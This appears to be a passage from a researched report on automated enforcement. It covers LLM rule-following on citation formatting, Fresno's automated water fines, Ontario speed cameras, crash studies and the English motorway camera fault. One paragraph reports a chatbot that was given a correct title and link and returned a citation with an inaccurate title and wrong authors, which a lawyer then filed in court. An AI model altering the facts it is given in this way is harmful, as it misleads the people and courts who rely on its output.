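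Drivers have no similar reason to value an official's mistakes, so the 8% figure is weak evidence about what they would want from traffic enforcement. The league also ran the survey before using the system in any major-league game. In total, 62% of players and coaches wanted the machine to have some role, and most of those wanted it used to decide challenges. Traffic cameras reverse that arrangement, because the accusation comes from the machine and the driver has to appeal to a person.

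### Adding a lawyer to the team

Few government software projects get seven years of testing. The usual advice for avoiding mistakes is to automate only clear laws and to put a lawyer on the development team. Surden, who moderated the 2013 session on the speeding experiment, is an influential source of the first idea. He argues that software can model a law when officials have so little discretion that outcomes are predictable, as with much of personal income tax.

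In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues tested the advice by asking fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into software that would tell members of the public how the law applied to the circumstances they entered. The researchers chose an excerpt with both clear and open-ended parts. Five teams had a single computer scientist, four had two, and six had a computer scientist and a legal expert. The computer scientists were advanced undergraduates or graduate students, and the legal experts were senior law students. The researchers collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings and other material as the teams worked.

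Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they generally presented the law as stricter than it was. This was true even when the team included a legal expert. The participants did not recognise the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were overconfident in their tools.

Escher and colleagues blame a difference in training. Computer scientists learn to reason from a fixed set of rules and ignore everything else, whereas lawyers learn to consider a rule's purpose and consequences too. One of their examples is a non-compete clause, which stops an employee from joining a rival firm. Someone who goes strictly by the contract will enforce the clause, but someone who considers the wider effects may release the employee because the clause harms workers or competition. A programmer needs a condition that the computer can test, and a lawyer's answer of "it depends" doesn't provide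 one.

This may also explain why the mistakes were usually too harsh. The basic prohibition is often the easiest part of a law to code, while the grounds for leniency depend on facts that the program doesn't collect. The students who coded the letter of the speeding law faced a milder version of this problem. They could easily compare a driver's speed with the limit, but they couldn't tell from that which violations an officer would have ignored.

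Six mixed teams of students are too few to give an error rate for professional software, and the analysis was mainly qualitative. The researchers argue that real projects share many of the same problems, including short deadlines and staff with no training in the other field. Government contractors also often leave testing out of their proposals to submit a lower bid.

Lawyers may still be useful in software development, since reviewing a full specification before anyone writes code is a different job from sitting beside a programmer for a few hours. Test cases would probably help too, because a team's confidence in its tool clearly did not show that the tool was correct. If a second group of lawyers had written down 50 imaginary debtors and the correct answer for each, a team could have run its tool on all of them and found many of its mistakes.

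### Can an AI model follow a rulebook?

With a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, an agency might not need to translate a rule into code. It could give the model the rule in plain English and the facts of a case, and ask for the answer. Dahl and Martínez (2026), in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, tested how well models follow detailed rules of this kind.

The *Bluebook*, the standard American manual for legal citations, has more than 500 pages of rules about how to abbreviate names, where to put dates and what to italicize. In one case, the comma before an abbreviation must be in italics but the comma after it must not. Lawyers find applying these rules tedious, and it takes very little judgement. Almost every question also has a correct answer that a researcher can look up, which makes the manual convenient for testing.

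Dahl and Martínez built a set of 2,058 questions from two legal writing textbooks and the footnotes of the *Harvard Law Review*. In 914 of them, a model received complete and truthful information about a source and had to write the whole citation. In the other 1,144, which were meant to help locate the models' mistakes, it had to fill in a missing fragment, such as the abbreviation of a court's name.

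Six models were tested on the full citations without being given the rules. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, got 51.3% completely right, and the worst, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 22.7%. The average was 42.6%. In a separate experiment with five law reviews, a model scored far below the average student in the competitions these journals use to choose their editors.

One word in the wrong typeface made an answer count as wrong, just as the wrong court did. A long case citation can have eight separate parts, from the name of the case to the year of an appeal. If a model got each part right 92% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all eight right only about 51% of the time (0.92 to the eighth power). A model can therefore apply most of the rules correctly and still fail on about half the citations. The same arithmetic applies to any decision that requires several correct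 steps.

The models also mostly ran in standard mode, without the step-by-step reasoning that newer systems can do before they answer. Dahl and Martínez tested one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its reasoning mode and got similar results. These were each developer's latest models at the time of the study, and later ones may well do better.

Giving the model the relevant rules raised accuracy only modestly, to 63.1%. Dahl and Martínez had more success when they divided the work. The model sorted the description of the source into labelled parts, such as the case name and the court, and an ordinary program then applied the formatting rules to those parts. This combination reached up to 85.5% accuracy.

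The more successful design resembles a speed camera, whose sensor doesn't set the threshold. Dahl and Martínez used AI to identify the facts and a program to apply the rule, so that the same facts always get the same answer. But somebody still has to write that program. Dahl and Martínez could check theirs against an answer key for the *Bluebook*, whereas the 52 programmers had no key for how many offences a minute of speeding should count as.

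Models can also introduce errors into the information they receive. In April 2025, a lawyer at the firm Latham & Watkins asked a chatbot to format a citation for an expert's statement to a federal court in California. She gave it the correct title, year and link. The chatbot returned a citation with an inaccurate title and the wrong authors, and she filed it. In an enforcement system, a model asked to put evidence into a standard form could similarly change a location or a name, and later steps could then apply the rule correctly to the wrong facts. British rules require a camera to protect its record against later changes, and a system that passes evidence through a language model would need a similar safeguard.

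### From a classroom exercise to a real penalty

In both the speeding experiment and the citation tests, the researchers supplied the facts. A real enforcement system has to establish them by identifying the right vehicle and determining which limit applied at that place and time, including any temporary limit for roadworks. A program could pass every test of this kind and still wrongly penalise a driver because somebody had entered an old speed limit.

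The exercises also leave out people's reactions. Nobody had to pay the mock tickets, so the students' programs could go on issuing them for a whole commute. A real driver might slow down after the first ticket. If 60 tickets arrived for one minute of speeding, the driver would complain, and the authority would probably correct the program quickly. Smaller errors are more likely to last, because a driver who receives one plausible ticket may pay it, even if a better reading of the law would have produced none.

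Baseball is the closest example of how such corrections happen. The league tried its system in real games and adjusted the strike zone when players and umpires objected. It could do this because the people affected were few, well informed and important to its business. Drivers are numerous, mostly don't know each other and see only their own tickets, so an agency would have to collect and study their complaints to learn as much as the league did.

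An error rate from a test is also hard to convert into a number of wrong penalties. If software made mistakes in 14.5% of cases, as the best citation system did, and handled the 2.5 million speeding offences that police outside London recorded in 2024, it would get more than 360,000 wrong in a year. This figure only illustrates scale, because formatting a citation and judging a speeding case are different tasks. Some mistakes would favour the driver, and reviewers would catch others before a letter went out. How many they caught would depend on their time per case and whether the evidence they had showed the mistake.

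## Field trials and crash studies: does near-certain punishment change behaviour?

In the summer of 2018, Fresno, California, began using water meter readings to fine households for watering their lawns at the wrong time. In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) describe a randomised trial of the system. Although the offence is very different from speeding, the trial measures deterrence more cleanly than most studies of traffic cameras can. As far as the researchers know, it was the first to randomly assign both the method of detection and the size of the penalty.

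### Fresno's trial of automated fines

Fresno lets residents water their lawns on only three nights a week in summer. Five part-time inspectors used to be the only people enforcing this rule. In summer 2016, 68% of households broke the rule at least once, and the inspectors penalised 0.4% of the violations.

The city already had a smart meter at every single-family home. The meter reports water use every fifteen minutes, but its readings don't show whether the water went to a sprinkler or a washing machine. The city therefore presumed that a household was watering outdoors if it used more than 300 gallons in an hour when watering was banned. As with baseball's strike zone, the machine enforced something slightly different from the written rule. A family could water a small lawn on the wrong night and stay under the threshold, and a family refilling a pool might exceed it.

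A lottery divided nearly 90,000 households into twelve groups. Three groups kept in-person inspections and nine got automated enforcement, with a threshold of 300, 500 or 700 gallons an hour. Households also faced full, half or quarter fines. On the full scale, the first month with a violation brought a warning, the second a $50 fine and the third a $100 fine. The average water bill was then about $79 a month. The city penalised nobody more than once a month, which avoided the question of how to count offences, on which the West Point programmers had disagreed. Before the trial, each household received a letter explaining how the city would check its water use and what the fines would be.

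The largest group, 45% of households, kept the inspections and the full fines. The table compares it with the automated groups taken together.

| July to September 2018 | In-person inspections, full fines | Automated enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Households fined | 0.1% | 14% |
| Hours in violation, per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Households with a violation in a given month | 51% | 47% |
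| Households that complained, per 100 each month | 0.12 | 0.92 |

Violations fell by 17% and summer water use by 3%. Households under automated enforcement appeared to water less rather than move their watering to the permitted hours.

An ordinary camera programme cannot show whether detection or the fine caused such a change, because the two often change together. A council that installs cameras may also replace a criminal fine with a smaller civil one. If speeding then falls, the higher chance of a penalty may be the cause, but nobody can tell how much a larger fine would have added. In Fresno, households were randomly assigned to groups, some of which had the same meters and threshold but different fines. The next table, calculated from Browne and colleagues' results, gives the fall in violations for each automated group. They counted violations at 300 gallons in every group, whatever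 threshold triggered a penalty.

| Threshold (gallons an hour) | Full fine | Half fine | Quarter fine | Average share of households fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25% | 24% | 26% | 27% |
| 500 | 23% | 16% | 12% | 11% |
| 700 | 11% | 7% | 10% | 4% |

At the strictest threshold, households facing a first fine of $12.50 cut their violations as much as those facing $50. Overall, Browne and colleagues found little evidence that the size of the fine mattered, but a stricter threshold clearly saved more water. In the middle row, the effect shrinks along with the fine, so the finding about fine size is most secure where the threshold was strict.

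The fines also had little time to change behaviour. The city issued only warnings in the first month, suspended penalties from 1 to 12 August, and added each fine to the following month's bill. Water use fell soon after households received notice of a second or third violation, before the fine appeared on their bill, so the notice itself probably had some effect.

A 17% fall is modest given how much more likely a penalty had become. The trial's design partly explains this, because Fresno detected nearly all violations but left many unpunished. Two-thirds of the automated households had one of the looser thresholds, so many of their violations cost them nothing. A household that had already received its July warning had no financial reason to stop until August. Browne and colleagues add that people may have programmed their sprinklers at the start of the summer and not changed them.

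Enforcement in the in-person groups also relied on meter data. According to the City of Fresno's *Actions related to a Pilot Program for Automated Enforcement* (2018), staff already used the data to decide which homes to visit, but they issued a notice only if an inspector saw the violation. The trial therefore mainly tested the removal of that human check. The meters had been able to find violations for years, but the need for an inspection had kept the number of penalties low.

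### How the complaints ended the fines

Browne and colleagues put the rise in complaints at 1,102%, although the rates in their main results table imply about 640%. Complaints were very rare to begin with, and fewer than one automated household in 100 complained in a typical month. Even so, the city could not keep up with the calls, and it stopped issuing penalties for twelve days in August so that staff could catch up.

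Staff logged 1,370 complaints and disputes over the three months. In 303 of them, the caller asked for a review of the notice or the meter reading, and 176 were about filling or draining a pool or spa. Other callers blamed a leak, a gardener or water theft. City staff still had discretion over leaks, pool refills and marginal violations, but they now had to use it over the phone, after the notice had gone out. An inspector at the house could have settled some of these cases immediately.

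Among households that received a warning, those in the automated groups were about 50% more likely to call than those an inspector had caught. This might mean people object more to being accused by a machine. However, the lottery did not decide who received a warning, and the violations inspectors caught may have been more obvious and harder to dispute. Wealthier households and heavy water users complained most, even though automated enforcement cut water use by a similar percentage across income groups.

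Fresno was also an unusually difficult place to try this. A taxpayers' association had sued to stop the city from installing water meters in 2006, and the city charter later barred the city from using them for billing until state and federal authorities threatened to withhold water deliveries. Some council members talked about "Big Brother" when they discussed the trial.

The city then made matters worse by expanding quickly. City of Fresno's *Actions related to updating water conservation measures* (2019) describes how it moved all its customers to automated enforcement in October 2018, as soon as the trial ended. Field staff had to come into the office to answer the phones, so the conservation programme suspended its field services, and customers grew angrier because they couldn't get through. On 1 November, the council halted all fines based on meter readings. (Browne and colleagues date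 the halt to the day after the trial.)

In April 2019, the council loosened the rules. It raised the threshold from 300 to 400 gallons an hour, added more watering hours and allowed each household one day of excessive use a month. It also halved the fines, because the trial had shown that their size made little difference. Inspectors could still fine people they caught, as KFSN's *Fresno's watering rules are changing* (2019) reported, so the same violation could bring a fine if an inspector saw it but only a letter if a meter recorded it.

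Browne and colleagues treat these changes as effectively outlawing automated enforcement, but the city's records describe a pause, with fines due to resume in May 2020. Staff then decided that the pandemic was a bad time to ask the council for them. In October 2024, they asked the council to allow meter-based fines again, arguing in City of Fresno's *Actions related to updating water conservation measures* (2024) that the city had no effective way to enforce its rules without them. The council tabled the request, then tabled a revised version in December.

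The Fresno results therefore support the defenders of automation on deterrence, since a likelier penalty changed behaviour even when the fine was small. They also support the critics on acceptance, since the penalties caused enough anger to end the programme. Better preparation might have saved it. The 500-gallon threshold led to fewer than half as many complaints as the 300-gallon one and still achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in violations, and the city could have hired people to answer the phones before it enrolled everybody.

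### Speed cameras in Ontario, on and off

Browne and colleagues expected automated enforcement to work faster on behaviour that people reconsider often and cannot program in advance. Driving is like this, and drivers in Toronto did respond more strongly than Fresno's households. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University studied mobile speed cameras in 250 school zones between July 2020 and December 2022. SickKids' *Automated speed enforcement significantly reduces speeding in Toronto school zones* reports that the cameras reduced the number of speeding vehicles by 45%. The number of drivers going more than 15 or 20 km/h over the limit fell further, by 83% to 87%, according to Parachute's *Q&A with Dr. Linda Rothman on Automated Speed Enforcement (ASE) in Toronto* (2025), an interview with the study's senior author.

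Many drivers still went a little too fast. The City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement* reports that operating speeds fell from about 50 to 44 km/h in 40 km/h zones, and from 63 to 60 km/h in 50 km/h zones. Engineers usually define the operating speed as the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed. Even small reductions matter, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car has about 23% less energy at 44 km/h than at 50.

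Researchers disagree about how long the effect lasts after a camera is removed. The hospital's team found that speeding returned to its earlier level. The City of Toronto's *Automated Speed Enforcement Program Evaluation* (2023), which also used comparison sites without cameras, found that part of the reduction remained at 39 sites between 28 and 45 days after removal. Drivers may take weeks to notice that a camera is gone.

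Ontario banned camera enforcement from 14 November 2025, which provided a much larger test. In Brampton, a city next to Toronto, the cameras stopped issuing tickets but continued to measure speeds. They recorded 31,581 speeding incidents in the last week of enforcement and 71,258 in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to figures that a city councillor gave to CP24 (2025). The roads and cameras were the same in both weeks, so the obvious difference was the threat of a ticket. The comparison covers only one week on either side of the ban, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

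Later figures from other cities show the same pattern. CP24 (2026) reports that Toronto staff found higher operating speeds at 101 of 104 sites after the cameras were removed. *Ottawa speed cameras are gone, and now speeders are back* (Helmer, 2026) reports that compliance with the speed limit in Ottawa fell from 87% to 41% in three months. According to Global News, only 16% of drivers at the city's original pilot sites kept to the limit before the cameras were installed, and compliance then rose every year for four years. If the sites are comparable, some of the improvement lasted through the first winter without cameras, but most drivers had evidently been slowing down to avoid a ticket.

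In Fresno, cutting the fine to a quarter of its original size made little difference at the strict threshold, while removing the penalty altogether in Brampton made a large difference. People seem to respond more to whether they will be penalised than to the size of the penalty. However, the two studies looked at very different activities, and neither city tested large fines.

Police officers could not easily create the same threat of punishment. *One more sign should do it* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Toronto's cameras issued 628,165 speeding tickets in 2025 before the ban, about 43 times the roughly 14,500 issued by the police traffic unit set up for road safety.

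### Do crashes fall too?

Slower traffic should mean fewer and less serious crashes, but the Toronto school-zone researchers did not measure injuries. The broadest evidence on crashes comes from *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?* (2010), a review by the health research organisation Cochrane. Thirty-five studies met the review's standards, and all 28 that measured crashes found fewer after cameras were installed. Near the cameras, total crashes fell by 8% to 49%, and fatal and serious crashes by 11% to 44%.

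The reviewers rated the studies as moderate in quality at best. They concluded that cameras were worthwhile but did not calculate an overall effect, because the studies differed too much and many had weak methods.

One common weakness is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one nearer the average. In Fresno, households' water use rose in the weeks before a warning or fine and dropped afterwards. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because a household is most likely to get a notice in a week when it uses more water than usual. Browne and colleagues warn about this, but it does not affect their main results, which compare whole groups formed by lottery.

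The problem arises with cameras because authorities choose sites with bad crash records, as the National Academies recommend. Suppose a city has 200 junctions, each with a true average of four crashes a year. By chance alone, about ten of them will have eight or more crashes in a given year, averaging about 8.7. The city puts cameras at five of the ten. Even if the cameras have no effect, those five junctions will average about four crashes the next year, and crashes there will appear to have fallen by 54%.

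The five bad junctions without cameras would reveal the mistake, because their crashes would also fall to about four. Suppose instead that cameras prevent one crash in five. Crashes would fall to 3.2 at the camera sites and 4 at the others, a true benefit of 20%, but comparing the camera sites before and after would show a 63% drop. The exaggeration is usually smaller than in this example, because real junctions differ in how dangerous they are.

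Some study designs deal with this much better than others.

| Design | Does it deal with regression to the mean? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Camera sites before and after | No | Safer cars or less traffic may also explain a fall |
| Comparison with ordinary sites | No | It corrects only for changes that affect all roads |
| Comparison with sites that had equally bad records | Mostly | The sites may differ in other ways |
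| A long earlier period, leaving out the bad years that led to the camera | Mostly | The road or its traffic may have changed since |
| Crash trends across a whole city | Mostly | Other policies may have started at the same time |
| Random choice among eligible sites | Yes | Crashes are rare, so the trial needs many sites |

Mexico City illustrates the problem with whole-city trends. *Evaluation of road safety policies and their enforcement in Mexico City, 2015–2019* uses an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in crashes before and after a policy begins. But in 2015 the city introduced speed cameras together with lower speed limits and higher fines, so researchers could not tell which of the three had caused any change in the trend at that point, whereas Fresno's lottery could separate the effect of detection from that of the fine.

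Regression to the mean also weakens Cochrane's argument from consistency. If many of the 28 studies covered sites with bad records, they could all find a fall partly because crashes at those sites were returning to normal. The results for wider areas, which show reductions of 9% to 35% in all crashes, are more reassuring because one junction's bad year affects them less. The longer studies also found that the improvement lasted or grew, and a return to normal after one bad year would not explain an improvement that kept growing.

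The speed results are even less vulnerable to chance, because a busy road produces thousands of speed readings a day but perhaps a few crashes a year. In Ontario, a provincial law also ended enforcement everywhere on the same date, regardless of each site's recent record. Overall, speed cameras very likely reduce speeding while they operate and likely prevent crashes, but how many crashes they prevent is much less certain.

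### Why red-light cameras are different

Cochrane's review covers speed cameras, and its results do not carry over to red-light cameras. Drivers who obey a speed limit have more time to react and hit things less hard, but stopping suddenly for a red light can be dangerous if another car is close behind.

When the light turns amber as a car nears the junction, the driver may decide that carrying on is safer than braking hard. A camera adds a likely fine for carrying on, so more drivers will brake. This should prevent side-on collisions with crossing traffic, but it may cause more rear-end collisions.

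A count of violations, or even of crashes, is not enough to judge whether a red-light camera is worth having, because some types of crash cause serious injuries more often than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a junction has ten side-on and ten rear-end crashes a year, and that a camera reduces violations and changes the crash figures to six and fourteen. There are still twenty crashes. If a quarter of side-on crashes and a tenth of rear-end crashes cause a serious injury, serious injuries fall from 3.5 to 2.9 a year. If rear-end crashes rose to twenty-two instead of fourteen, serious injuries would rise to 3.7.

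Speed cameras can also provoke sudden braking when a driver spots one late, but a fairly simple remedy is to warn drivers in advance. *Using Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data* reports that Pennsylvania's roadworks have signs 500 and 1,000 feet before the camera, and that drivers get a ticket only above a tolerance of 11 mph. A warning sign helps less at a traffic light, because drivers know about the junction but not when the signal will change.

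A longer yellow light gives drivers more time to stop gently. If a city strictly enforces a light with too short a yellow, drivers have a reason to brake harder. Loma Linda's experience suggests that a city should check its signal timing before it installs a camera.

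## Official reviews and audits of wrongly issued speeding penalties

A camera that slows traffic can still penalise drivers who have done nothing wrong. For at least four years, 154 cameras on England's motorways and major A roads sometimes enforced a speed limit that had already changed. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, has counted about 2,650 times since 2021 that these cameras wrongly recorded a driver as speeding. The failure is unusually well documented because ministers had to explain it to Parliament and then commissioned a review.

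### A camera ten seconds behind its sign

Some English motorways have variable speed limits. Electronic signs show a lower limit when traffic is heavy, mainly to prevent stop-start jams, and cameras enforce the current limit. The signs and cameras are separate systems, so each change to a sign has to reach the camera. According to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), the camera is supposed to wait ten seconds after a change before enforcing the limit, to give drivers time to adjust.

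After an upgrade that began in 2019, a camera could apply a different limit from the one on the sign for about ten seconds. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* gives the example of a sign that shows 60 mph while the camera still applies the previous limit of 40. Suppose a driver speeds up when the sign changes and passes the camera six seconds later at 58 mph. The driver is within the limit on the sign, but 12 mph above the speed at which police normally start to act in a 40 mph zone.

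The fault also caught some drivers before they had enough time to respond to a new limit, according to *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, transport minister Lightwood's written statement to Parliament of 16 December 2025. A car at 60 mph covers about 270 metres in ten seconds.

In the example, the camera measures the car's speed correctly, and only the speed limit on file is wrong. The second measurement that British rules require would have agreed with the first, and the authentication code would have protected the record with the wrong limit in it. An operator checking the case would have seen a clear photograph, a readable plate and a speed well above the limit on file.

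A more careful operator would probably not have helped. National Highways' temporary fix was to send police extra data to filter out the false cases, which suggests that reviewers had previously lacked the information they needed. Hartzog and colleagues want a person in the process partly because a person may notice that data is missing, but that is hard to do when the record looks complete.

### Nine months from the first warning to the switch-off

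The first known warning came in January 2025, when Avon and Somerset Police raised a single case with National Highways, according to Auto Express' *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction*. The article also reports that National Highways at first thought the problem affected only one place on the M5. Most of the later dates come from Lightwood's statement.

| Date | Event |
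|---|---|
| 2019 | The camera upgrade begins |
| 2021 | Start of the period for which National Highways has counted false activations |
| January 2025 | Police tell National Highways about one case on the M5 |
| 10 September 2025 | National Highways tells the Department for Transport, after a driver's challenge |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the fault is national |
| 17 October 2025 | National Highways tells its supplier to stop sending variable-limit cases to police |
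| 15 December 2025 | National Highways discloses the fault to the public |
| 17 November 2026 | The government publishes its review and announces the end of the cameras' type approval |

If the false activations continued at their average rate, about 400 of the 2,650 happened between the first warning and the switch-off. Once ministers knew the fault was national, stopping new cases took only four days.

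The government waited another two months to tell the public. Lightwood explains that it feared an announcement before it had a solution ready would undermine confidence in enforcement and perhaps change how people drove. The fear was reasonable, given how quickly speeding rose in Brampton when the cameras there stopped issuing tickets. But drivers who had wrongly received points kept them during those two months, and most had no way of knowing they had grounds to complain.

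The solution also proved less ready than ministers thought. Lightwood announced in December 2025 that the Home Office had approved it. Parallel Parliament's *Motorways* (2026) reproduces a parliamentary answer from February in which he still described introducing it as a priority. In October, a year after ministers had learned the scale of the problem, his successor on the issue, Justin Madders, said that the solution was being tested (Ames, 2026, *Speed camera go-slow continues*).

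### Cancelling 36,000 cases

Those 2,650 false activations were roughly 1 in 2,260 of the about 6 million on the affected cameras. Police do not act on every activation, so fewer than 2,650 drivers were penalised as a result. Many more cases were cancelled, because the National Police Chiefs' Council told every affected force to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. GB News' *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts* puts the total at more than 36,000 cases in 22 police force areas. Irwin Mitchell gives the same figure for speed awareness courses alone, and Lightwood adds that police were dropping thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions.

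Forces therefore cancelled at least 13 cases for every known false activation. If the cancelled cases had included false activations at the average rate, only about 16 of the 36,000 would have been false. Most of the other drivers had presumably been speeding and avoided a penalty because police could no longer rely on the evidence.

This is a serious problem with automated enforcement that an error rate does not measure. If an officer misreads a speed gun, the police can drop that case or, at worst, review that officer's other cases. On the motorways, every case depended on the same connection between camera and sign, so a fault in about 0.04% of activations cast doubt on every case.

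Drivers who were wrongly penalised were promised refunds and the removal of their points, but other losses are harder to repair. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Young asked about people who had lost their licence through accumulated points and then lost their job (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The transport minister, Lord Hendy, replied that National Highways would consider evidence of such costs. Lord Burnett said that points also raise insurance premiums, and that insurers may not tell customers how much of an increase is due to them. Hendy thought that comparing one year's premium with the next would be acceptable evidence if nothing else had changed.

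### The Westall review and the end of type approval

The government appointed Tracey Westall, a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, to investigate. The department oversees National Highways, so her independence was limited. According to the department's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026), she was to establish the cause, trace how the warning was passed on within National Highways, and examine how the company had checked its suppliers' work. Her terms of reference ruled out any finding of liability or individual blame.

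*Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) reports that Westall found ten missed opportunities to bring the problem under control. Ames's blog is openly hostile to National Highways, but he quotes Westall's conclusions directly. She found that the company had made little use of its data and had wrongly assumed that it knew the problem's cause and scale. It did not follow its own crisis procedures, and senior leaders were slow to take charge. Westall also listed "voices not heard" and a limited understanding of the technology.

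All ten opportunities came between the first warning and the public announcement, a period of less than a year, but the fault lasted at least four years. A better-run company would have acted sooner once somebody complained, but it might still have needed the complaint to discover the fault.

Testing for the repair then uncovered a possible second fault, from the same 2019 upgrade, that could affect when the cameras activated. Madders told Parliament in November 2026 that the Home Office had decided to revoke the cameras' type approval. The Home Office's *Submission process guidance* explains that the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988 makes approval a condition for using readings from such cameras in certain traffic cases. Without approval, the cameras are now in effect useless for catching speeding drivers, according to *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis,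 2026). National Highways is ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement.

Type approval had not prevented any of this. Much of it concerns whether a camera measures speed accurately and keeps the record secure, but Hendy told the Lords that the fault lay in "the interaction of two systems". A laboratory could test a camera thoroughly and still miss such a fault unless it also changed the signs while cars were passing.

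Routinely comparing the times of sign changes with the times of camera activations might have found the problem years earlier. National Highways eventually identified the false activations in its records. Lord Moylan asked Hendy what checks the government makes on local councils' traffic cameras, and Hendy said an audit process existed but he could not describe it in detail.

### Right speed, wrong penalty

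A penalty can be wrong even when the speed is right, as it was on the English motorways. Two other cases show how.

In February 2025, Ireland's police withdrew 1,871 speeding notices from a camera on the N17 road in County Mayo. They had already put penalty points on 800 drivers' licences. Garda Síochána's *Statement* (2025) explains that the original camera had developed a focus fault during testing, and that its replacement went into service without a valid calibration certificate. The replacement was accurate, and it passed when the contractor, GoSafe, had it certified the day after discovering the problem.

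The drivers had been speeding, so these notices were not false positives. Police cancelled the notices because officers had failed to follow police procedure. The certificate matters because drivers cannot test a radar unit themselves and have no other assurance that someone has tested it. If police could ignore a missing certificate whenever the camera later turned out to be accurate, they would have little reason to get one in advance.

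The N17 case also exposed a weakness in how police checked calibration certificates. They used to ask for proof of calibration only when a case reached prosecution, so a driver who paid the penalty did not prompt a check. Nobody caught by this camera had yet received a summons, and GoSafe found the problem in a routine quality check. Police now ask for the certificate when a camera is installed or changed, and GoSafe confirms the status of every camera weekly.

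A court found that a 40 mph limit on the A20 in London, between Sidcup and Swanley, was invalid, which put 66,000 fines in doubt, according to BriefTea's *Court finds A20 40mph limit was invalid, putting 66,000 fines in doubt*. Each driver had received a £100 fine and three points, so the fines total £6.6 million. Some drivers faced losing their licence or job.

A perfect camera would have made this problem worse, because it would have fined every driver who exceeded the invalid limit. Police officers would have enforced the limit too, but far less often. At Toronto's ratio of camera tickets to police tickets, officers on the A20 would have issued about 1,500 fines.

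People may reasonably disagree about how badly the A20 drivers were treated, since they passed a 40 mph sign they had no reason to doubt and drove faster anyway. The English motorway drivers had no such warning, and some were penalised for following the sign. Even so, an authority that punishes people for breaking rules has to make those rules lawfully, and it can check this more easily than any driver can.

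| Case | Was the speed reading right? | What was wrong | Scale | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English motorways | Yes | The camera applied an old limit, or a new one too soon | About 2,650 activations | One challenged case |
| N17, Ireland | Yes | The camera had no valid certificate | 1,871 notices | The contractor's routine check |
| A20, London | Nothing suggests otherwise | The limit was invalid | 66,000 fines in doubt | A court ruling |

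Human reviewers had not looked in any of the places where these errors occurred. A picture of a speeding car does not show whether the camera is certified or whether an authority set the speed limit properly.

A camera can also identify the wrong person. If someone copies another car's number plate, the camera may record the speed and plate correctly, but the penalty notice will still go to an innocent owner. When cameras are used to detect conduct, such as holding a phone while driving, the images can also be misinterpreted.

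Ireland's state auditor has since reported on wrongly issued penalties too. Faults with two fixed cameras invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences and hundreds of thousands of euros in fines, according to Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*. One of the two may be the N17 camera, so the totals may overlap, and the 2,700 offences may not all be measurement errors. The audit is still useful because it came from outside the police. An auditor can trace refunds, so its findings need not depend on how widely the camera operator chose to look for mistakes.

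### What an error rate leaves out

Ministers and National Highways made the English fault sound small by saying that it affected fewer than 0.1% of activations, or fewer than two a day, on cameras covering 0.2% of England's roads. Ames objects to the last figure because National Highways' whole network is only about 2.4% of English roads. By his reading, the fault affected every camera of this model, which enforces variable limits on smart motorways.

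The figures are accurate, but a driver who has received a penalty needs to know the chance that it is wrong, which depends on how close the activation was to a change in the speed limit. Suppose that one activation in 1,000, or 6,000 of the 6 million, came within ten seconds of a change. Nearly all the false activations would be among these 6,000, so about 44% of that group would be false, compared with almost none of the rest.

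The average is therefore a poor reason for an official to dismiss a complaint. A driver who says the sign had just changed is describing the one circumstance that makes an error likely. The official needs to look up when the sign changed, and the driver may need the same record to contest the case. It is up to the courts whether drivers have a right to see such data.

At the motorway cameras' error rate, more than 1,100 of the 2.5 million speeding cases that police outside London recorded in 2024 would have been wrong. Most of those people would have faced a fine or a wasted morning on a course, but a driver who already had points could have lost their licence. The error rate does not measure this difference in harm.

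Drivers also have little chance to protect themselves from such a fault. A driver can try to avoid a speeding fine by obeying the signs, but some drivers on the English motorways were penalised for doing so.

### Errors with a common cause

Camera errors often happen together because they have the same cause. An invalid speed limit makes every penalty under it wrong, and a late signal affects every driver who speeds up before it arrives. Mistakes by individual officers are more scattered, even if the average number is the same.

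If 100 officers each penalise 100 drivers a year, and each penalty independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 100 of the 10,000 penalties will be wrong every year. If a single camera system issues all 10,000 instead, and each year it has a 1% chance of a fault that makes every penalty wrong, the long-run average is also 100 a year. But on average, 99 years out of 100 will have no wrong penalties, and the remaining year will have 10,000.

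An inspector who checked this system in an ordinary year would find no mistakes. In a sample of 500 penalties issued by officers, the inspector would probably find several, and might recommend replacing the officers with the machine. A proper comparison would have to consider both how often the machine fails now and what could make it fail everywhere at once.

Double-checking is also less effective when errors are correlated. If two measurements are each wrong once in 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one case in a million. But if both are compared with the same out-of-date speed limit, the second adds no protection against that error. An independent check would have to use a different source for the limit, such as a photograph of the sign.

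Using more than one supplier can limit the damage from a camera fault. Adrian Cadd, who runs the British arm of the camera maker Jenoptik, told Highways News that the motorway fault affected only one type of camera, which his company did not supply. He had a commercial reason to say so, but Lightwood also lists average-speed cameras among the methods police could still use. If every camera in the country had been the same model, police would have had to rely on patrols.

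Errors that share a cause are at least easier to correct once someone understands the cause. National Highways could search several years of records for the same fault and give police a list of the false activations.

### Why these errors stay hidden

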